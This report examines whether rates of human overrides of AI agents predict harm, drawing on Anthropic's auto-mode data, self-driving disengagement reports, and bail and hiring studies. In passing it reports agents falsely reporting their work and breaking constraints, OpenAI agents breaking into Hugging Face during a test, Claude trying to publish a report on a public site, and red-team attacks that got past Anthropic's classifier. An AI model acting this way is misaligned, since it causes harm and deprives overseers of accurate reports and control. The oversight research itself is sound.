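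A fall in total breakdowns can hide a change in the kinds that occur. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns between developers and agents became less common over time, but that violations of the developer's constraints and false reports by the agent made up a growing share of them. If breakdowns fell from 10 to 6 per hundred sessions while the share involving a broken constraint rose from 10% to 20%, these violations would rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per hundred sessions, even though developers would have fewer reasons to object overall.

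The override rate can also fall because an agent has improved. *Wink* (2026) describes a live A/B test of a system that detects when a coding agent is going wrong and steers it back. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when the system was on. The share of the agent's tool calls that failed also fell by 4.2%, from 5.29% to 5.07%. Because the test had a control group, it is better evidence of cause than a trend over time. But a failed tool call is often just a command that returns an error, and the test measured both outcomes over the same period. It therefore shows that overrides and errors can fall together, but doesn't show that a team with few overrides will have fewer accidents later.

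Anthropic reports a larger change among its own employees. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, a drop of 39%. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. A vendor could reasonably cite these figures as a sign that the product was improving. They are also evidence against the idea that employees had simply stopped caring about the results.

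Anthropic's figures can't show that interventions predict harm. Claude sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged whether each task had succeeded. Anthropic gives the success rate only for the most difficult of four categories, while the figure for interventions is an average per session, so a shift towards shorter or easier sessions could have lowered that average. An agent can also succeed more often while doing more harm. For example, it might go from completing 30 of 100 hard tasks to completing 60, while the number in which it deletes something it shouldn't rises from one to two.

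For explanations, the closest result comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who found that agents' reports left out slightly more when developers later changed or removed the code. The studies of time to understand tested whether people could answer questions or spot errors in prepared examples. None followed an organisation to see whether quicker understanding led to fewer accidents.

Overrides are also rarest where people are least involved. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably somewhat too high. If the same pattern holds within a company, its override rate will mostly reflect the simpler work.

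In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during a security test. There was probably no override rate that could have warned of this, because neither OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) nor *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, describes anyone approving individual actions. On-call staff investigated an earlier test run on 27 June but, according to OpenAI, advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

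### Harm in Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic has also published a comparison that counts harm directly. In May and June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

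Among flagged sessions where people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This result comes from real work and agrees with the earlier experiment, in which paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands.

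But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. The next table combines Anthropic's two percentages with invented totals to show why this matters.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 120 (2.4%) |

Harmful sessions would be equally common in both modes if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often. If they flagged them five times as often, harmful sessions would be nearly twice as common in auto mode. If they flagged both modes equally often, harmful sessions would be less than half as common in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, and there are reasons to expect them to differ. For example, a session might be flagged because the agent attempted something dangerous, even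 if the classifier then blocked it. That would add harmless sessions to the flagged auto mode group and lower the percentage that are harmful.

Nobody assigned sessions to modes at random. Auto mode wasn't yet the general default, so people or their employers had mostly chosen it. Those who chose it may have had better backups or less dangerous work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Or they may have used it for long, ambitious jobs with more chances to go wrong, which would make it look less safe than it is.

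Anthropic also reports no check of the model's grades against human judgement, and the model might have graded the two modes differently if it could see which one a session used. The article does not give the number of flagged sessions. Chance could plausibly explain a gap between 6.3% and 2.4% if each group had 100 sessions, but would be an unlikely explanation if each had 1,000.

Even a perfect version of this study would not show whether override rates predict harm, because it compares two ways of reviewing an agent's actions rather than people with high and low override rates. Anthropic could test this more directly by grouping the accounts that used manual approval by how often they denied prompts in April, then comparing serious harm in all their sessions in May and June. If the accounts with few denials had less harm after adjusting for their tasks, that would support using the override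 rate as a sign of safety.

### Disengagements of self-driving cars

Other fields have kept records of overrides for longer. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report overrides, called disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or another concern. Companies also report their mileage, so anyone can calculate a rate per mile. The latest annual reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

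The department states that it didn't design the reports for comparing companies, and a ranking by miles per disengagement could be misleading. Suppose one company tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which they do once every 1,000 miles. Another tests on quiet suburban roads, tells its drivers to wait until the car makes a clear mistake, and reports one disengagement every 10,000 miles. The second company's disengagement rate is a tenth of the first's, but its cars could be more dangerous on the same road.

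Companies could also leave many miles out, because the reports exclude driving on private roads, in other states, in simulations and by less automated systems. They exclude cars operating under a deployment permit too, which a company needs to offer its service to the public. As a company moved from testing to deployment, its most mature driving would therefore no longer count toward the rate. A similar problem affects coding agents when their most trusting users turn off permission prompts.

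The California DMV has abandoned disengagement reports as a measure. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The department had more than ten years of reports, but its conclusion is a judgement rather than the result of a statistical test against crashes. Outside commenters had also asked for the change, partly to avoid the burden of reporting events unrelated to safety.

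California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced the replacement rules in April 2026. Companies now have to report a takeover only when the driver is responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or loss of performance that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. They also report miles travelled, collisions, and cases where a driverless car gets stuck. Under the department's February proposal, hard braking counts when a test car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) under strong deceleration on a faster road.

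Police can add evidence that companies don't control. From July 2026, California officers who see an apparent traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The new rules still use some overrides, but they separate them by cause and present them alongside exposure and harm. An operator of a refund agent could do the same by reporting denials of unauthorised payments separately from edits to the wording of emails, alongside the number of refunds and the losses the finance team finds. Under California's approach, someone has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a failure or a precaution, and a company that wants good figures has a reason to call it a precaution. The operator would need to guard against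 this in its own reporting.

### Dismissed clinical alerts

Hospital clinicians override most alerts from decision-support software, often around 90%. Most alerts therefore don't change what clinicians do, but the override rate doesn't measure whether patients are harmed as a result. To find out, another clinician has to read the patient's record, judge whether each override was right, and check what happened afterwards.

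Suppose clinicians dismiss 900 of 1,000 alerts at each of two hospitals. Reviewers judge that 95% of the dismissals were right at the first hospital and 60% at the second, which leaves 45 wrong dismissals at the first and 360 at the second. The override rates are the same, but the second hospital has eight times as many wrong dismissals. Not all of those will injure a patient, so even this count doesn't measure harm directly.

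Anyone borrowing these rates for agents also has to turn them round first, since dismissing an alert corresponds to approving an agent's action.

### Hiring managers and judges

The study closest to a full predictive test is about hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers at different times in different locations. The test produced a recommendation about each applicant, which managers could ignore. Workers stayed about 15% longer after the firms adopted the test.

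The researchers then compared managers who had similar pools of applicants. Those who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner on average. Managers might have been accepting shorter stays in return for more productive staff, so the researchers also looked at output per hour in the firms that recorded it. They concluded that this trade-off was unlikely to explain the result.

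This design has most of what is needed to test whether override rates predict harm. The override came before the outcome, how long workers stayed didn't depend on the manager's opinion of the decision, the study covered many locations, and the comparison accounted for the applicants. Here, a high override rate predicted a worse outcome, apparently because many managers overruled the hiring test out of bias or error, not because they knew something the hiring test didn't capture. However, leaving a job early isn't a serious accident, and the average doesn't show that any particular override was wrong.

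Some US judges see an algorithm's recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and they can override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most, the overrides were no better than rejecting recommendations at random. The data came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

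But the other 10% of judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. Neither a ranking of judges by how often they overrode the algorithm nor an average for the whole court would show which judges these were. A team that reviews agents could have the same mix. If it calculates each reviewer's override accuracy, it may find that it should send doubtful cases to two or three people instead of discouraging everyone from overriding.

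Bail decisions also have a measurement problem that applies to agents. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can see whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime after release. Comparing the released defendants of strict and lenient judges would be misleading because the two groups differ, so Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods to estimate accuracy despite the missing outcomes. Similarly, if someone denies an agent's payment, nobody can see whether it would have caused a loss. An independent auditor can often judge the proposed action instead, which is easier for a payment than for a person's future behaviour.

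A later study shows that override rates can change a lot without much effect on outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct, the harm that detention is supposed to prevent, changed little. The override rate alone would have shown judges agreeing more with the algorithm, which could have been mistaken for better decisions. The judges were responding to public scrutiny, much as an agent's reviewers might respond to a manager's target.

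### Why a high rate can point either way

In the hiring study, more overrides were associated with worse results, and around elections, fewer overrides made little difference. The equation for the override rate shows how both can happen. Suppose that in a typical deployment, 10% of the agent's actions are faulty, and reviewers stop half of the faulty actions and 2% of the sound ones. The override rate is then 6.8%. Three other deployments each differ from this one in one respect, and all three have an override rate of 9.2%.

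| Deployment | Faulty-action rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Faulty actions approved, out of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Worse agent | 15% | 50% | 2% | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| More careful reviewers | 10% | 74% | 2% | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| Overcautious reviewers | 10% | 50% | 4.7% | 9.2% | 5.0% |

If deployments differ mainly in the quality of their agents, those with more overrides will have more harm, and b in the regression will be positive. If they differ mainly in how carefully people review, b will be negative. If they differ mainly in how often reviewers stop sound actions, b will be close to zero. The third case resembles the problem California's regulator described, where many takeovers were precautions. A reviewer who blocks a sound refund usually only delays it, whereas the hiring managers' exceptions did damage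 because they replaced good advice with worse decisions.

A predictive test on coding agents could therefore find a strong relationship that disappears or reverses among agents that handle payments. The relationship could also change within one company, because differences in override rates between teams might come mostly from the agent's mistakes in the first year and more from reviewers' habits after the agent improves. Researchers who also recorded catch rates and false override rates could see which was happening and rely less on a single coefficient.

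### When prediction doesn't lead to prevention

Even a measure that predicts failure accurately may be a poor reason to intervene. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) explains this with three quantities. The first, p, is the share of tasks the agent would fail if left alone. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that an intervention would turn into successes, and the disruption rate, d, is the share of successes that it would turn into failures.

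The intervention rescues p × r of all tasks and spoils (1 − p) × d of them. It improves the overall result only if the first is larger than the second, which is true when:

p > d ÷ (r + d)

If interrupting an agent rescues 20% of failing tasks and spoils 10% of successful ones, it raises the success rate only when the agent would otherwise fail on more than 33% of tasks (10 ÷ 30). If the agent fails on 15% of tasks, interrupting it will rescue 3% of all tasks and spoil 8.5%, so the success rate will fall by 5.5 percentage points. The paper advises first running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, to estimate the agent's failure rate and the shares of failures rescued and successes spoiled. If the share of successes spoiled is higher than the share of failures rescued, interrupting helps only when the agent fails more than half the time. In that case the paper recommends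 generating more than one attempt and selecting the best.

This calculation gives a rescued task and a spoiled task equal weight. An organisation worried about serious harm would weight them differently. If one failure is as bad as ten spoiled tasks, the threshold becomes d ÷ (10r + d), which is 10 ÷ 210, or just under 5%. The same interruptions would then be worthwhile for an agent that fails 15% of the time. A team that sends payments and a team that drafts emails could agree on how well a measure predicts failure and still be right to respond to it differently.

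## Using the measures to decide on more autonomy

Companies have to decide how much an agent may do before researchers have established whether override rates predict harm. A team can still decide carefully if it considers one type of action at a time and relies mainly on direct counts of faults:

1. Define one class of action and write down how much harm is tolerable.
2. Measure how often the agent is at fault in that class, how many faults reviewers catch, and how many actions they can review properly.
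3. If the expected harm is within the limit, extend the agent's autonomy for that class alone.
4. Keep counting faults and harm after the change.
5. Withdraw the extra autonomy if a trigger chosen in advance occurs.

No trial appears to have tested these steps together. Most of them resemble advice in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

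### Defining the class and the limit

"Issuing refunds" is too broad a class because it includes both a $15 refund to the original card and a $4,000 refund to a new bank account. A team might start with refunds of up to $100, to the original card, on orders from the past 60 days. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two sets of actions can look equally powerful but differ in how far the damage spreads, how easily people can audit it and whether they can undo it. Even a mouse click can confirm the deletion of a database. The team should therefore define the class by what the action can change and whose authority the agent uses.

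The payment system should enforce the $100 limit, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. IMDA likewise prefers fixed rules at the system level for higher-risk actions.

A hard limit also protects against rare, expensive faults that a sample can miss. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. If one fault in 10,000 costs $1 million and the rest cost $40 each, the average is $140. A team that examined 3,000 faults would have a 74% chance of seeing none of the $1 million faults, and would then estimate the average at $40. With the limit enforced, no single refund can cost more than $100, even if the sample missed the expensive faults.

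In the examples below, the team tolerates up to 15 wrong refunds a day and one disclosure of a customer's data a year.

### How faults grow with volume

The number of faulty actions that get past reviewers equals the number of actions times the faulty-action rate times the share of faults that reviewers miss. If an agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, 1% are faulty and reviewers catch 90% of those, one faulty refund goes out each day. The table shows what could happen if the volume rises to 5,000 a day, assuming that reviewers also stop 2% of sound refunds.

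| | 1,000 a day, 90% caught | 5,000 a day, 90% caught | 5,000 a day, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty refunds | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Caught | 9 | 45 | 30 |
| Sent out | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

If the extra load cuts the catch rate to 60%, five times the work produces twenty times as many wrong refunds. The override rate, which counts both correct and mistaken overrides, falls slightly, so a manager who watched only that rate might think the agent had improved.

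The 60% is invented, but heavier loads could plausibly have this effect. If a proper review takes 90 seconds, 1,000 refunds a day need 25 hours of review and 5,000 need 125. At 5,000, the staff who handled 1,000 would have 18 seconds for each refund. Testers in Anthropic's experiment also caught less during long sessions, though they were doing a different task. A team should measure its own catch rate by raising the volume in steps and planting errors at each step.

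If the team can't hire more reviewers, it could review only some of the refunds. Careful review of a random 1,000 out of the 5,000 would catch 9 of the 50 faulty ones and let 41 through, which is worse than reviewing all 5,000 in a hurry. But if the team could pick out a riskier 1,000 that contained 40 of the faulty refunds, reviewers would catch 36 and let 14 through, just within the limit of 15.

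The same arithmetic can justify stopping review altogether. At 1,000 refunds a day, reviewers prevent nine wrong refunds. If each costs $40, review saves $360 a day, but the 25 hours it takes cost $625 at $25 an hour. Without review, ten wrong refunds would go out each day, which the team has said it can tolerate. At 5,000 refunds a day, 50 wrong ones would go out, so the decision to stop review holds only for the smaller volume.

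### How much evidence is enough

If reviewers catch 54 of 60 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 95%. If an agent produces 50 faulty refunds a day, about two to ten of them would get through. Planting one error per hundred refunds would supply 60 in six days at the original volume, which is enough to notice a fall from 90% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the team would need about 200 planted errors before the change and 200 after it.

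Serious harm is rarer, so measuring its rate takes much larger samples. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, so after 3,000 sessions without serious harm, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.1% with 95% confidence. One case in the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

A rate of 0.1% would still allow one serious case a day at 1,000 sessions a day, and five at 5,000. To show that the agent discloses customer data no more than once a year, the team would need more than a million refunds without a disclosure, or about three years at the original volume. The team would do better to stop the agent from accessing data it doesn't need.

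The formula also requires sessions to be independent. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. If every attempt were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common, and counting the 72 scenarios instead raises the bound to about 4%. Similarly, 3,000 refunds from one quiet week are weak evidence of how an agent will perform in the week after Christmas.

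### Tests that need no reviewer

A team can test the agent itself before relying on anyone to catch its mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton, proposes measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the simplest ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed | 5 of 5 runs succeed: 1; 4 of 5: 0.36 |
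| Robustness | Success rate under changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 | 68% ÷ 80% = 0.85 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 90% confident, 80% successful: 0.9 |
| Discrimination | Chance that the agent was more confident on a success than on a failure | Guessing: 0.5 |
| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) | 1 − (8% × 0.25) = 0.98 |

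Each score can mislead when reported alone. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. An agent that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a team choose which refunds to check. The team also needs to measure discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its correct decisions from its wrong ones.

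The safety score can also be the same for frequent minor violations and rarer severe ones. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 2% of tasks scores 0.98, the same as the agent in the table. The paper leaves safety out of its overall average so that good scores elsewhere can't hide serious violations, but a team should also count the severe ones separately.

The Princeton group tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and on simulated customer service that included refunds, running each task five times. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Models often failed on a repeat attempt at a task they could solve. Most handled technical faults such as failed tool calls well, but many were still sensitive to reworded instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved only on customer service. The newest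 models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

The customer service results come from only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. A language model judged the violations, and the group tried only one agent design on each benchmark. Developers have since released stronger models. A company should therefore run the tests on its own work. It could replay 200 past refunds five times each in a copy of its systems, then repeat them with reworded requests and simulated payment failures.

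*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests that organisations require minimum scores before an agent leaves a pilot, and higher scores as its autonomy grows, but it sets no numbers. It also warns that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal. For agents that change outside systems or keep memories, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability, which mean roughly whether the system can recover from a failure and whether people can keep control of it. It cautions that deployment decisions can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. Repeating the test on a second sample would show whether the team would make the same decision.

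Once the agent is at work, the team can count reversals, near misses and confirmed incidents. A near miss is a faulty action that something stopped before it did harm. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A count of incidents alone would leave out this serious mistake.

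Near misses usually accumulate faster than incidents, so they can reveal a problem earlier. However, their number depends on how well the checks work, and a fall may mean that the checks have started missing problems. Confirmed incidents from complaints or bank records are harder to misread, but they are found only after the damage is done.

### Extending autonomy and taking it back

The team can start by letting a random 5% of the refunds in the class go out without approval. At 1,000 refunds a day, that is 50 a day, or 3,000 in 60 days. If the team then raises the share to 25%, the next 3,000 will take 12 days. Refunds that still need approval serve as a comparison group. If losses rise in both groups, as they might in a busy season, the extra autonomy probably isn't the cause.

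IMDA suggests limiting which users, tools or systems are involved when an agent is first rolled out. Its case study is GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which first gave coding agents only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. GovTech is now extending them to other agencies and plans to include contractors later. The case study doesn't report how many faults or harms occurred, so it can't show how much safer the gradual rollout was.

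The trigger for withdrawing autonomy should be specific enough that nobody has to argue about it during an incident. For example, the team could audit 300 unreviewed refunds a week and withdraw autonomy if it found eight or more faulty ones. At a 1% fault rate, it would expect to find three, and would find eight or more by chance in about 1% of weeks. If the fault rate tripled, it would find eight or more in about two-thirds of weeks. A single confirmed case of serious harm should also trigger withdrawal, without waiting for the audit.

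The team should also repeat the measurements when it switches to a new model, because the old results describe a different agent. IMDA classes model updates and adjustments to autonomy as material changes that may require a full governance review, while small prompt changes may need only a lighter one.

Withdrawing autonomy works only if people can take the work back. If the agent now handles 5,000 refunds a day and the company has kept enough staff for 25 hours of review a day, restoring approval for every refund would bring back the 18-second reviews. To avoid that, the team would also have to cut the volume to 1,000 a day. Reviewers may also have lost some skill by then, which is another reason to keep a random share of cases under review throughout.

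### What each measure can decide

Each measure can support some of these decisions but not others.

| Measure | Can help decide | Can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Where to audit, and when to investigate a change | Whether to extend autonomy |
| Catch rate | Whether human review works at a given load | Whether the agent can work without review |
| Time to understand | How many reviewers a given volume needs | Whether a quick review was a good one |
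| Explanation quality | Which summary to show reviewers, if it improves their decisions | Whether the action was sound |
| Faulty-action rate from a blind audit | Whether to stop approving cheap, reversible actions | Whether rare, serious harm is under control |
| Consistency, robustness and the agent's prediction of its own failures | Whether the agent is ready for a pilot | Whether live monitoring can stop |
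| Reversals and near misses | Whether to pause an expansion | How much serious harm to expect |
| Confirmed incidents | Whether to withdraw autonomy | Whether a new agent is safe, if there have been few sessions |

Time to understand also limits how many agents one person can supervise, but only at the quality of review that the team measured.

### The dispute over routine approval

Anthropic and Mitchell et al. agree that people stop paying attention when they have to approve one action after another. Anthropic's solution is to replace most of the approval prompts with an automated check, while Mitchell et al. would redesign the review around the reviewer's needs.

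When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The strongest evidence for this approach is still the experiment in which the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did.

Anthropic also had outsiders attack the system. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared its successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks in that figure. Among attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The Trajectory Labs result is weaker evidence for auto mode because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded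 only 0.09% of the time even without it, which left almost no room for improvement.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, and judge related actions as one batch. At important moments, the software would show reviewers a question, such as what evidence would change their mind. Reviewers who missed planted errors would take a break, change tasks or receive training. Several people would share long or high-stakes jobs.

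The warning about skill loss could apply when auto mode returns to manual approval. By then the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, so the user has to judge an unusually difficult session and may not have been following it. A defender of auto mode could reply that users who approved every prompt by reflex weren't following the session either.

Their positions are closer than they appear. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. They disagree mostly about actions in between, such as installing a software package or changing a shared setting.

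Anthropic compared its classifier with ordinary prompts rather than redesigned ones, and Mitchell and colleagues list proposals without testing them. Hossain and colleagues' comparison of approval screens suggests that better design may help people catch more violations, though violations were unusually common in that study. Redesigned review also takes time. If recording a decision first adds 30 seconds to each refund, reviewing 5,000 refunds a day would take another 42 hours daily. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

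A randomised trial in real work could settle much of this. Researchers would assign developers to ordinary prompts, auto mode, redesigned review, or auto mode with redesigned review for selected actions. They would plant obvious and subtle faults, count wrongly stopped actions, measure the time people spent, and have someone other than the reviewers record serious harm. They would also test how well people handled sessions that auto mode returned to them, at the start and again after six months.

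The results would support Anthropic's approach if redesigned review caught few faults that the classifier missed. Mitchell and colleagues would have the better case if redesigned review kept its catch rate through long sessions, or if auto mode users became worse at taking over. The trial would have to be large to compare serious harm directly. It would need about 4,700 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% of sessions to 0.5%. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would need about 47,000, and more still because sessions by the same developer resemble each other. A vendor could run a trial of that size, but few of its customers could.

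### What the rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Singapore's framework sets an acceptable override rate, catch rate or review time.

Article 14 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse what it does, and stop it safely. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

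These duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and essential services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending regulation, published by the Council of the EU, refers to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

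Many agents will fall outside Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A shop's refund agent probably isn't, while an agent that screens job applicants probably is. A company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding human approval, because the draft guidelines summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox classify a system by its purpose and area of use. Those guidelines cover only classification, and *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance on the obligations will follow. *Regulating AI Agents* also argues that the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems designed to work largely without people.

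Singapore launched its framework as a set of guidelines on 22 January 2026, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and regular audits of whether that approval works. The May 2026 version names override rate and response time as indicators for those audits. IMDA treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping and a short response time as a possible sign of automation bias or fatigue. Yocco's guide uses a low override rate to choose tasks for full automation, but under IMDA's guidance the same rate could be a reason to audit the reviewers.
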